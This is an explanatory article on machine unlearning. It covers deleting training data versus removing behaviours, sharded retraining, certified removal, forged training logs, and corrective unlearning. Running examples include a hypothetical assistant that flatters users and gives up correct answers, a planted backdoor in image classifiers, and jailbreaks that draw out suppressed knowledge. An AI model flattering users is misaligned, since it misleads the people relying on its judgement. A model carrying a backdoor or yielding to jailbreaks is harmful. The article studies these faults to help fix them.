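# Machine unlearning after deployment: deleting data and changing behaviour

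## What does it mean to make a trained model forget?

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove things a trained model has learned. The target may be one person's medical record, a series of novels, knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, or a habit such as agreeing with whatever the user says. Researchers coined the term for removing personal records and other identifiable data, then extended it to the other targets. Much of the confusion in the field comes from this broader use, because a method that works properly for a medical record may do nothing about a habit.

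### How a model holds what it has learned

A language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, is a very long calculation. Text goes in, and out comes a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might follow. The numbers that enter the calculation are the model's *parameters*, and even a small language model has billions of them. *Training* sets their values. A program runs the model on a stretch of existing text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes this error, the *loss*, smaller:

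θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ(x; θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, x for the example, ℓ for the loss, ∇ℓ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. The program repeats the step over a very large body of text.

Developers usually train in stages. *Pretraining* is the long, computationally intensive stage on general text. *Fine-tuning* continues the same procedure on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as sample conversations that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning takes far less computation. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) put the pretraining of Llama2-7b, a small open model from Meta, at more than 184,000 hours of graphics processor time, compared with about one hour for their own fine-tuning of it.

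Developers want *generalisation*, which is good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines training as reducing error on a finite set of examples, and learning as reducing the expected error on the whole population from which those examples came. A model that has processed ten thousand polite apologies can write a new one, and it could still do so if any one of the ten thousand had been missing.

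This is also why nobody can simply erase an entry from a model. A database keeps each customer's record in a known place, so deleting one leaves the others unchanged, but a model doesn't store its training examples separately. Each example changes the parameters a little, later examples change them further, and the effects of all the examples end up mixed together. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) describes the parameters as a compressed representation of the training data, and points out that deleting a person's file from storage changes nothing in the model unless the developer trains it again. Compression doesn't make the data safe either. The same report mentions that researchers recovered accurate addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

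Cao and Yang (2015) give a more everyday example of deleted data still affecting recommendations in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". Google Now, a recommendation service, then kept sending news about the show to the owner's phone, even after he deleted the search from his history.

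Many deployed assistants have a database alongside the model that holds saved conversations, user profiles or documents to search. Operators can erase entries from it as they would from any other database. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call this *state deletion* and warn that erasing an entry does not by itself remove its influence from anything the system has derived from it.

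In principle, retraining a model without the unwanted data always removes that data's influence from the parameters. The *forget set* F holds the examples to be removed from the full training data D, and the *retain set* D∖F holds the rest. Training from scratch on the retain set produces the *retrained reference*, the model that would have existed if F had never been included. (Strictly, it produces a family of models, since training involves chance and two runs never end with quite the same parameters.) Researchers often call this retraining the "gold standard". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) keeps the phrase in quotation marks because retraining removes only what someone can identify in the training data. Retraining is also prohibitively slow for a large model, so most of the early research looked for a faster way to get the same result,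 and for a proof of how close the faster method comes.

### How the aim widened

Bogen and colleagues trace the idea of machine unlearning to work by Cauwenberghs and Poggio, more than two decades ago, on "decremental learning" for support vector machines, a type of classifier. Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. They had three kinds of user in mind: people who want their private data back, security teams whose detectors an attacker has fed with false examples, and people like the laptop's owner, whose recommendations a stray entry has spoiled. In each case they wanted a system to forget both the data and its *lineage*, meaning everything computed from it. Their baseline was retraining, which took over a day to remove one polluted sample from Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Cao and Yang removed it in less than a second by storing the training data's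 contribution as a handful of sums and subtracting the sample's contribution from each.

European law made this work urgent. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten". Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations* explains that this right concerned the results of searches for a person's name. Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling by that October, according to Cao and Yang. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, contains a broader right to erasure. Many researchers think it covers trained models too, but Bogen and colleagues stress that lawyers have not settled the question.

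In *Making AI Forget You* (2019), Ginart, Guan and colleagues describe an e-mail one of them received from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers were to stop using their data. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. Ginart and colleagues interpreted the request literally and sought a model that looks as if it had only ever seen the remaining participants' data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the same ideal, achieving what retraining would but faster, as the common goal since Cao and Yang.

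This definition loosened with generative models. A classifier that sorts pictures into cats and dogs has the same two possible answers before and after unlearning, but a language model can write almost anything, so people began to ask for changes in what it writes. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama2-7b. Their stated goal was still to imitate retraining without the books, but they had no retrained model to compare with and judged success largely by what the fine-tuned model wrote. Asked who Harry Potter is, it described a British actor, writer and director. Given "Ron and Hermione went", it wrote that they went to the park to play basketball. These results were striking for an hour of computing, but the forgetting was shallower than it looked. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions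 in Russian quite easily drew out what the model still knew about Harry Potter.

In the same month, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, gave up even the goal of matching a retrained model. They wanted to stop harmful answers, leaks of copyrighted text and false statements. Their forget set consists of bad prompts paired with bad replies, which a company can gather from user complaints or from testers who provoke the model on purpose. The pairs need not come from the training data. They are examples of a general fault, and the method should also work on similar cases outside the set. The method succeeds if the model's reply moves as far as possible from the bad one while replies to ordinary prompts stay close to the original. Yao and colleagues accept a nonsensical string as a success on a harmful prompt, though no one would expect a retrained model to answer that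 way. They also define the retain set differently, as a sample of ordinary prompts on which the model should stay as it was, whether or not they were in the training data.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) then moved from particular samples to whole fields of knowledge. Their 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. An unlearning method does well if it lowers the model's score on these questions while preserving its general abilities. The questions roughly mark out the knowledge to be removed, and no list of training documents defines it.

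By 2026 researchers disagreed about what "machine unlearning" should mean. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for what Ginart and colleagues asked for, the removal of specified training data, judged against a retrained model. They would give refusal, suppression and editing their own names. Triantafillou and colleagues would instead call the removal of specified examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing the concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Both groups see two distinct problems but apply "unlearning" to different ones, so a claim that a model has "unlearned" something means little unless the reader knows what its makers were trying to achieve.

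### Two complaints about one assistant

Suppose a company fine-tunes a pretrained language model on 50,000 of its past support conversations, releases it to the public as an assistant, and then receives two complaints.

(a) A former customer learns that forty of those conversations are hers. They contain her address and an account of an illness, and she wants them taken out.

(b) Users report that the assistant flatters them. It calls a weak business plan brilliant, and it gives up a correct answer as soon as someone objects.

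The customer's complaint is about specific data. An engineer can find her forty conversations, which are the forget set, and the other 49,960 are the retain set. To build the retrained reference, the company would go back to the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning on the retain set alone. If she also appeared in the pretraining text, the job would be far larger. The company still has to work out whether there is a less expensive method than repeating the fine-tuning, and how it could show her that the method had worked.

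Complaint (b) is about how the assistant tends to act across many situations, and it doesn't identify particular rows in a training file. The flattery may come from the courteous tone of thousands of support conversations, from the pretraining text, or from both, and quite possibly no single conversation taught it. The users do supply examples, but the assistant produced those replies after its training had ended, so they are not in the training data for the company to delete. The company could use them as a forget set in the looser sense of Yao and colleagues. It would then have to decide how far the change should reach, since most people would not call it flattery to tell a nervous beginner that a first attempt has promise. Yoon and colleagues see the same difficulty in a request to forget bomb-making, where someone has to decide whether to remove only the step-by-step instructions or also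 the chemistry around them. That is a policy choice, which can't be settled by inspecting the training data.

Resolving one complaint does very little to resolve the other. Without the customer's forty conversations, the assistant would almost certainly still flatter users, because the remaining 49,960 train it to do so. And even if the assistant stopped flattering users, its parameters could still hold traces of the customer's conversations.

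### Three things that "forgotten" can mean

*Data deletion* makes a model indistinguishable, or nearly so, from the retrained reference. The standard is likeness to that reference, and it does not require silence or ignorance. Triantafillou and colleagues emphasise that if the retrained model gets a deleted example right by generalising from other data, the unlearned model should get it right too. For the former customer, data deletion would mean an assistant that acts as if her forty conversations had never entered the fine-tuning, even if it can still guess her postcode from her street because other customers lived nearby. (Xu and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for erasing the source record, which on its own would leave her where the laptop's owner was.)

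Some requests are to remove the knowledge or ability itself, whatever data produced it. *Capability removal* means that the knowledge or ability is gone, and that restoring it is no easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. For example, an assistant that had lost its habit of flattery would need as much training to relearn it as one that had never flattered anybody. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round the refusal. Li and colleagues explain that even a jailbroken model could reveal little if it lacked the dangerous knowledge. A low score on a set of questions cannot establish capability removal, because a model may fail the questions and still hold much of what it would need to answer them.

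*Suppression* stops the output but leaves the knowledge or ability behind it in the parameters. A company can suppress output by training the model to refuse or answer differently, or by putting a filter between the unchanged model and the user. Bogen and colleagues find that most unlearning methods for generative AI are forms of suppression, and they think such methods have more in common with *alignment*, the effort to make models act as their developers intend, than with removal. One would expect suppressed material to resurface, as the Harry Potter material did in Russian. If a company used suppression to address the second complaint, the assistant would stop praising bad business plans when users ask in the usual ways, but the tendency would remain and some other phrasing might bring it out.

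That may be good enough for the users, who want straight answers and don't particularly care about the parameters, but not for the former customer. If the company had the assistant refuse every question about her, anyone who noticed the refusal could infer that her data had been used in training. Nothing in the training of the reference model, which is retrained without her data, would make it treat her name differently from any other stranger's.

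## How can training data be deleted from a model, and what is guaranteed?

A company that wants to honour the former customer's request without retraining in full can use exact or approximate methods. *Exact* deletion gives the same result as full retraining but takes less computation, because developers organise the original training so that they later repeat only part of it. *Approximate* deletion instead adjusts the parameters of the finished model, and the best versions come with a proof of how much the result can differ from a fully retrained model.

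### Splitting the data before training

The best-known exact method is SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer randomly divides the training data into S separate parts, called *shards*, and trains one model on each. The models share nothing during training, so an example in shard 7 can affect only model 7. To classify a new input, the system runs all S models and takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities. When a deletion request comes in, the developer removes the example from its shard and retrains only that shard's model, since the other models never used the example.

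Dividing each shard's data into slices saves more time. The developer trains on slice 1, saves a copy of the parameters, trains on slices 1 and 2 together, saves another copy, and so on. To delete an example from slice 4, the developer goes back to the copy saved just before slice 4 was added and retrains from there without the example. For a single request, this cuts the expected work within the shard by at most a third, and it requires only extra storage.

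If the developer follows the procedure, each possible resulting system is guaranteed to be exactly as likely as it would have been if the example had never been in the training data.

The savings depend on how many requests arrive. With 20 shards, one request means retraining one twentieth of the system. Now suppose the developer collects K requests and handles them together. A given shard escapes one random request with probability 1 − 1/S and escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K, so the expected share of shards to retrain is

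1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, ten requests affect 40% of them, and fifty affect about 92%. Handling the fifty one at a time would take as much computation as two and a half full trainings, since each request means retraining one of the 20 shards. A company without shards that had to act on each request immediately would need fifty full retrainings. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding loses its advantage over one full retraining once a batch contains more than about three times as many requests as there are shards.

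Adding shards raises that limit, but each model then learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues deleted examples 4.63 times faster than by retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. Results were much worse on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Deletion was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs for which the right class was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, because each shard held too few pictures of each class. In a similar test with ten shards, starting every model from one already trained on public data closed most of the gap, leaving a loss of about four points in the accuracy of the first guess.

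Bourtoule and colleagues defend the method's narrow range by citing an estimate that real deletion requests concern about one training example in a million. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, object that splitting the data breaks up relationships between examples, and that retraining even one shard takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large and requests keep coming.

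*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a method that avoids retraining for most requests by returning to Cao and Yang's idea of storing sums. The predictor has a small fixed part, which captures the overall structure of the data, and a large part made of running totals, from which the developer can subtract an example's contribution. In tests, a deletion had a 0.5% chance of forcing a complete rebuild. The method came within two points of SISA's accuracy on 11 of 15 image, text and table datasets, and deletion was between 4 and 483 times faster on average on tasks with few classes. Language models are very far from having few classes, because they choose each word from tens of thousands of candidates.

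### Adjusting the parameters, with a proof

Approximate deletion moves a trained model's parameters to roughly where retraining would have put them, and "roughly" needs a definition. The usual one, which Triantafillou and colleagues set out, borrows from *differential privacy*, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data. Let A be the training procedure and U the deletion procedure. U achieves *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every dataset D, every forget set F and every collection R of possible models,

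Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped.

Training involves chance, so retraining and deletion each produce a distribution of possible models. R can be the set of models with any given property, such as completing the customer's street name with her house number. The definition limits how much more or less likely that property can be after deletion than after retraining. If 1% of retrained models had it, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 at most about 2.7% of unlearned models could have it. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the deletion is exact. When ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times the 1% rate, so all of the unlearned models could have the property.

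Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, found a fast way to meet this definition for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. The training loss of such a classifier is *convex*. Plotted against the parameters, it forms a single bowl, and training finds the bottom. At the bottom, the pulls of all the training examples cancel out. Take one example away and its pull is missing, the bowl changes shape a little, and the bottom moves. The slope and curvature at the old bottom are enough to estimate where the new one lies, and a *Newton step* goes straight there:

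w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the vector of trained parameters, Δ is the deleted example's contribution to the slope of the loss, and H, the *Hessian*, is a matrix describing the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. Statisticians call H⁻¹Δ the example's *influence function*, and methods built on it are called influence-based updates.

In least-squares regression the bowl is an exact parabola and the step lands precisely on the new bottom. In logistic regression, a standard method for sorting things into two classes, it lands nearby. Guo and colleagues prove that the slope left over there is never larger than

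4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where n is the number of training examples, C is a ceiling on the slope from any one example, γ is a ceiling on how fast the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. The error therefore shrinks as the dataset grows, and a weak penalty makes the bound much worse.

An approximate deletion can bring the parameters close to those of a model retrained without the deleted example and still reveal that the example was used. Guo and colleagues imagine a dataset in which each example has its own parameter, which training leaves at zero if that example is missing. After an approximate deletion, the parameter might be tiny but not zero, and anyone who looked at it would know that the example had been there. Guo and colleagues therefore mask the remaining difference with noise. Before training, the developer adds a random linear term to the loss,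 so that afterwards nobody can tell whether a small displacement of the parameters comes from that term or from a deleted example. The errors left by each deletion add up, and the developer has to retrain once their total exceeds a limit that depends on the amount of noise.

Within these limits, the method is fast. For a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, a deletion took 0.04 seconds, while training took 15.6 seconds. A classifier of scenes in photographs could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, but supporting that many lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Unusual examples, such as oddly shaped digits, were harder to remove than typical ones because they had shifted the parameters more.

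Bourtoule and colleagues wanted a deleted example to have no influence, so they rejected this kind of guarantee, which allows a small one. Guo and colleagues think their own standard is, if anything, stricter than many people who ask for deletion would expect. The proof becomes fragile when a model has many parameters relative to the number of training examples, even if the loss is convex. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that a single Newton step then requires so much noise, even for one deleted example, that it damages parts of the model that should stay intact, while two steps require far less noise.

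### Why language models are mostly out of reach

Yoon and colleagues call exact deletion "rarely attainable for large-scale models", and proofs of approximate deletion are not much easier to obtain. One reason is that a developer has to create the shards, or add the tilt to the loss, before training starts, so neither is possible for an assistant already in use. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that certified methods generally place requirements on the earlier training or need more than the forget set. Most practical methods for language models are what the paper calls "local", meaning that they work mainly from the loss on the forget set, so those guarantees do not cover them. Their results also depend on the path the earlier training took, which can differ between two developers with the same data.

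The amount of computation required is an equally serious problem. An assistant with 20 shards would consist of 20 language models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, and all of them would have to run for every word of every reply. The Newton step requires the Hessian, a matrix whose number of entries is the square of the number of parameters. For a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, that is about 5 × 10^19 entries, and inverting the matrix takes far more computation than filling it in.

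Liu and colleagues reduce this computation by leaving the Hessian out. They reason that learning a new example whose effect on the parameters is exactly opposite to the deleted one's would cancel it, and that moving the parameters *up* the slope of the deleted example's loss has the same effect. This step takes little computation, but without the curvature the developer can't tell how far to move the parameters. Liu and colleagues warn that the step can "over-forget", and they add a correction based on the remaining data. In their experiments the method compared well with its rivals. However, the bound that Guo and colleagues proved applies only to the full Newton step.

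Guo and colleagues also say their method does not support models with non-convex losses, such as neural networks. Retraining a neural network can end at a different minimum of the loss from the original model's, and the slope and curvature at one point give little information about other minima. As a partial workaround, they built a classifier of film reviews by leaving RoBERTa, a language model already trained on public text, unchanged and training only a linear layer on top. Deleting a review from that layer took 0.07 seconds. The guarantee covers only the linear layer, so it does not extend to deleting text used to train RoBERTa.

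In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) achieved exact deletion in language models by replaying part of their training. The developer records everything that determines how a training run proceeds and keeps a copy of the parameters from before the model trained on the unwanted data. To delete that data, the developer repeats the run from that copy with the unwanted examples contributing nothing. After a random 5% of the examples were deleted from Pythia 2.8B, an open model, all 2,775,208,960 stored values matched those of a separate run without the examples, bit for bit. Llama 3.2 1B also matched exactly after 400 of 4,000 examples from TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, were deleted.

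The match is impressive, but it was shown under narrow conditions. Both models are small, the replay covers a continuation of training rather than all of pretraining, and it worked on a single graphics processor with fixed software. Abdullah X does not claim that replay takes little compute. If the unwanted examples are scattered through the run, the developer has to replay nearly all of it.

Other researchers have sought proofs of approximate deletion that don't require convexity. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes non-convexity as a key barrier and lists several attempts to overcome it. Most rely on estimates of the Newton step that take less computation, or on further training with added noise. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) uses the second approach. It limits how far each training step can move the parameters, adds random noise at every step, and proves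 an (ε, δ) guarantee for the resulting model.

It is hard to know how useful such certificates are in practice. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tested certified methods by estimating a lower bound on ε from the models themselves. For one method based on clipping the model, the estimate was close to 0 even when the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. Either the method deletes data far better than anyone has been able to prove, or the test is too weak to detect what remains. The gap between test and certificate was much smaller for convex losses. So the certificates are most informative for the simplest models and offer little assurance to a company with a chat assistant.

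### What finished parameters can prove

If the company does retrain and the customer asks for proof, it might offer her the new parameters or a log listing which conversations went into each training step. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither would be sufficient proof.

Each training step uses a small group of examples, a *minibatch*, and moves the parameters by the average of the changes computed for each example. Different minibatches can have nearly the same average. A dishonest company can therefore go through its training log, find each step that used the customer's data, and replace that minibatch with one that excludes her data but would have moved the parameters almost identically. The altered log describes a training run that never used her data but ended at the parameters the company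 already had. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

They tried it on a small network for reading handwritten digits. Their program drew minibatches at random and kept the one whose effect came closest to the logged step. With 1,000 images in a minibatch, the forged step missed the logged parameters by a distance of about 0.000001. When the program could draw on only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the distance was still below 0.0001. Someone checking a log has to tolerate small discrepancies because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so a forged step can pass if its error is within that tolerance.

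Later work suggests that forging is harder than this. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) reports one analysis that found exact forging unrealistic given computers' limited numerical precision, and another that found forging difficult and detectable. The bit-for-bit replay in Abdullah X's experiments also suggests that, on tightly controlled hardware, a checker could require an exact match, which would make forging much harder. Thudi and colleagues left language models to future work.

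Their main conclusion would hold even if forging were hard. The (ε, δ) definition compares the distributions of models that two procedures produce, so no single set of parameters can satisfy or violate it. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods have rigorous guarantees, but somebody still has to check that the company ran the certified method. A claim of deletion is therefore about a process, and an outsider can test it only by checking whether the procedure removes an example's effect and whether the company carried it out.

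One proposal is *verifiable computation*, in which the company supplies evidence of exactly which data it used in each calculation. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that this would also require controls on where the data came from, since a company could openly compute with the substitute minibatches. They expect checking to take too much computation for an ordinary user and suggest that a regulator might do it on users' behalf. For simple models, checking can require only modest computation. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) presents a deletion method that an outsider can check by computing one slope for each remaining example. The method requires a strongly convex loss, so it does not apply to language models.

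### The forty conversations

For complaint (a), the company can repeat the fine-tuning without her conversations. This is exact deletion for the fine-tuning stage, and it needs no added noise or vote among weaker models. The company needs only to have kept the pretrained model, the conversations and the settings. It can't use a certified Newton step, because it didn't add a random linear term to the loss before training and the loss isn't convex.

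If requests like hers arrived every week, repeating the whole fine-tuning might become tedious, and the company might instead split the data into 20 shards and train a separate model on each. The amount of retraining would then depend heavily on how it divided the data. If her forty conversations were scattered at random, about 87% of the shards would contain at least one of them, and the models trained on those shards would need retraining. If the company kept each customer's conversations together, all forty would be in one shard, and it would retrain only one model, on the remaining 2,460 conversations.

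Either way, the company must also delete the old assistant, its backups and any copies saved after her data came in. If her words were also in the pretraining text, exact deletion would mean repeating the pretraining, which no company is likely to do for one person.

She cannot confirm any of this by talking to the assistant. Statistical tests for whether an example was in the training data can give her some evidence, but not proof. The company can help her most by giving access to an independent auditor, who would check that her forty conversations are missing from the data for the new run, watch or repeat the run, and confirm that it produced the model now in public use.

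## Why can a behaviour survive the deletion of the data that taught it?

Suppose the company tries to remove the flattery the same way it handled the former customer's request. An engineer searches the 50,000 support conversations for agents gushing over a customer's idea, deletes the ones she finds, and repeats the fine-tuning. The new assistant may well flatter people about as much as the old one did, even though the deletion was exact. A model learns a habit from many examples, so the new one can still learn to flatter from the conversations she missed.

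### How much a single example matters

Triantafillou and colleagues describe two ways to measure what one training example does to a model. Both compare models trained on all the data with models trained on everything except that example. The first is the example's *self-influence*, which Feldman proposed in 2020 as a score for memorisation:

self(i) = Pr_{f∼A(D)}[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr_{f∼A(D∖{i})}[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

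Here xᵢ is the example's input, yᵢ is its label, and f is a model that the training procedure A produces from the data shown. The score is how much including the example in the training data raises the probability that the model gives it the label yᵢ. If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair", models trained on it can learn to answer "chair", but models trained without it almost never will, so the score is close to 1. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat photograph, the score is close to 0 because models can learn the label from the other cat pictures.

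*Cross-influence*, which Kulynych and colleagues defined in 2025, uses the same subtraction but looks at the prediction on a different example, j:

cross(i, j) = Pr_{f∼A(D)}[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ] − Pr_{f∼A(D∖{i})}[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ]

Both formulas are for classifiers, though related scores exist for language models. Together, the scores help predict what deleting data will do. If the examples in the forget set have low self-influence and low cross-influence, deletion changes little. If they have high self-influence and low cross-influence, the model gets worse at predicting those examples but few others, roughly as one would expect for a customer's house number. If both scores are high, predictions on other examples suffer too.

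A typical flattering conversation probably scores low on both measures, because hundreds of others resemble it. Summing the individual scores also doesn't give the influence of a group. If a thousand conversations teach the same habit, removing any one leaves 999 that still teach it, so each has a cross-influence near zero, although together they may account for nearly all of the habit.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) compares a model trained on ImageNet photographs with one retrained without some of them, called the forget set. The original model classified 84.06% of the forget set correctly. The retrained model still classified 33.07% correctly, because it had learned enough from the remaining photographs. When each model gave a list of plausible labels instead of a single answer, the retrained model's lists included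 the right label almost as often as the original's.

### Two targets for the same forget set

Triantafillou and colleagues call data deletion *untraining*. Its target, for a forget set F, is the retrained reference. *Unlearning*, in their sense, can start from the same F but treats it as a sample of some behaviour. Let F_full be all the training examples that show the behaviour, including those nobody has found. The method receives only F, but it should produce a model indistinguishable from one trained on D∖F_full. It therefore has to generalise from F to the rest of F_full, much as training does.

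In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of the company's conversations contain flattery, and the assistant flatters users 80% of the time when it has an opportunity. Retraining it without 50 of those conversations lowers the rate to 79%, while retraining it without all 1,000 lowers it to 15%. Some flattery remains because the pretraining text also contains it.

A deletion method given the 50 conversations should leave the assistant flattering in 79% of cases. A rate of 15% would mean the deletion had failed, because models retrained without just those 50 don't flatter so rarely. A method for removing the behaviour should reach 15%, even when it is given the same 50 conversations. Those conversations are 5% of the flattering ones, but deleting them achieves only about 1.5% of the possible reduction in flattery. The two methods should produce the same result only if the forget set already contains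 every example of the behaviour.

Even 15% might not satisfy the users who complained. The reference model never trained on flattering support conversations, but it can still flatter.

Deletion can also leave behaviour unchanged when a developer has trained the model with differential privacy, which limits how much the result can depend on any one example. Such a model already meets the (ε, δ) standard for deleting a single example, so the correct deletion procedure is to leave the model as it is. The guarantee weakens for larger requests. In the simplest form of differential privacy, where δ is zero, an ε for one example becomes kε for k examples. Suppose ε is 0.1 and each conversation counts as one example. Including a given conversation in training can then make any property of the model at most 1.11 times as likely. For the former customer's forty conversations, ε rises to 4 and the limit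 rises to about 55 times.

A model can learn to flatter and still meet its differential privacy guarantee, because a habit that a thousand conversations share doesn't depend on any one of them. Removing the habit would take a substantial change to the model, even though deleting any one of those conversations would not.

Triantafillou and colleagues present their definition of unlearning as a sketch and acknowledge its limits. Developers usually can't list F_full, and a partial forget set could represent more than one behaviour. Fifty gushing replies, for example, could be a sample of flattery or of enthusiasm in general. The definition also fails for broad abilities such as detecting edges in images, which a model may learn from so many kinds of picture that there is no natural subset to remove. Flattery may be partly like this, since a model may have learned some of it from examples of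 ordinary politeness.

### When only part of the data comes to light

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know every example that teaches it, so they can test the effect of leaving some of those examples out of the forget set. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) planted two kinds of fault in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images.

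To create the first fault, the researchers put a small white pattern in the corner of 1% of the training images, 500 pictures in all, and relabelled them all as one class. The classifier learned to put any new picture with the pattern into that class, a fault known as a *backdoor*. To create the second, they swapped the labels on half the pictures in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each method from 10% to 100% of the altered pictures as its forget set, in steps of ten points, as if those were all they had found. To see whether the fault had gone, they measured accuracy on new pictures of the affected kind.

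Retraining from scratch without the forget set did not weaken the backdoor when that set contained fewer than 400 of the 500 poisoned pictures. Even removing 400 did not eliminate the backdoor, because the remaining 100, about 0.2% of the training data, could still teach it to the model. Faster methods that train further on the retain set had the same problem. Retraining worked better on the swapped labels, where accuracy improved steadily as the forget set grew.

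*Selective Synaptic Dampening* removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned pictures. The method finds parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set, and shrinks them. But it lowered accuracy on unaffected pictures by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, and it did not reduce the effect of the swapped labels. Schoepf (2024) later built a version, described in *Potion*, that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

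Goel and colleagues examined the parameters to find out why dampening worked on the backdoor but not on the swapped labels. The backdoor depended on a few parameters that were far more important to the forget set than to the retain set, with ratios of around 800. For the swapped labels, no ratio reached 200 and the fault was spread more widely, so the method had no small group of parameters to shrink. I expect flattery to be more like the swapped labels, because it is connected to politeness and to how the assistant judges a user's work.

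 That remains a guess, since the experiments covered only image classifiers.

Another test used lymph node scans with only two possible labels. A method that pushes a model away from its old answers also worked there with few poisoned images, because ruling out the wrong label leaves only the right one. Flattery has no single opposite, so an assistant that stops calling a weak plan brilliant could say many other things, some of them worse.

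Goel and colleagues conclude that deletion becomes a different kind of problem when the forget set is incomplete, because the developer must also work out from the known bad examples what the others are like. When the set is complete, the developer knows what to do and only has to find a way to do it with less computation. Results in learning theory suggest that identifying the remaining bad examples may be impossible when the known set is small and the fault is hard to detect.

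Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) tested forget sets containing only poisoned examples. Yoon and colleagues report that, across several kinds of attack and model, existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour the poison induced. Retraining without the poisoned data should have removed it, so these methods fell short even at deleting data. A behaviour may therefore survive because nobody found all the examples that taught it, or because the method didn't really delete the ones it was given.

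Near-copies can have a similar effect without any attacker. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, trained small image models on pictures and altered versions of them. They then removed only the originals, retrained, and reconstructed images from the new parameters that still closely resembled the deleted pictures. When the training data had contained no altered versions, they recovered little of the originals. In language models with one to three billion parameters, faster deletion methods also worked less well when the training data contained paraphrases of the deleted question and answer.

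The paper counts this as a failure of unlearning, even when the model is retrained from scratch. By the standard of data deletion, the retrained model succeeds, because whatever it still holds comes from other pictures. Meeting that standard would not protect the former customer if a support agent had copied her account of her illness into somebody else's conversation, because the model could still learn it from there.

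### A model with nothing left to delete

An unwanted output can also persist when the training data contains nothing an owner could ask to have removed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, a family of text-to-image models. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), its developers trained it on roughly 70 million images with Creative Commons licences, less than 3% of the size of LAION, a collection of images from the web.

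The CommonCanvas training data contains no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, so the model is like one after perfect deletion of those pictures. But the data does contain personal photographs, licensed by the photographers, from places such as Disney World. When given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a figure that a court could find substantially similar to the original. Alkhatib and colleagues obtained recognisable pictures of SpongeBob SquarePants from another CommonCanvas model.

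If the holiday photographs should have been deleted too, somebody has to decide where to stop. Bogen and colleagues discuss the same problem with Spiderman. A forget set of copyrighted images would miss photographs of people in Halloween costumes. A forget set that included comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form might well work, but the model would lose a great deal that nobody wanted to remove.

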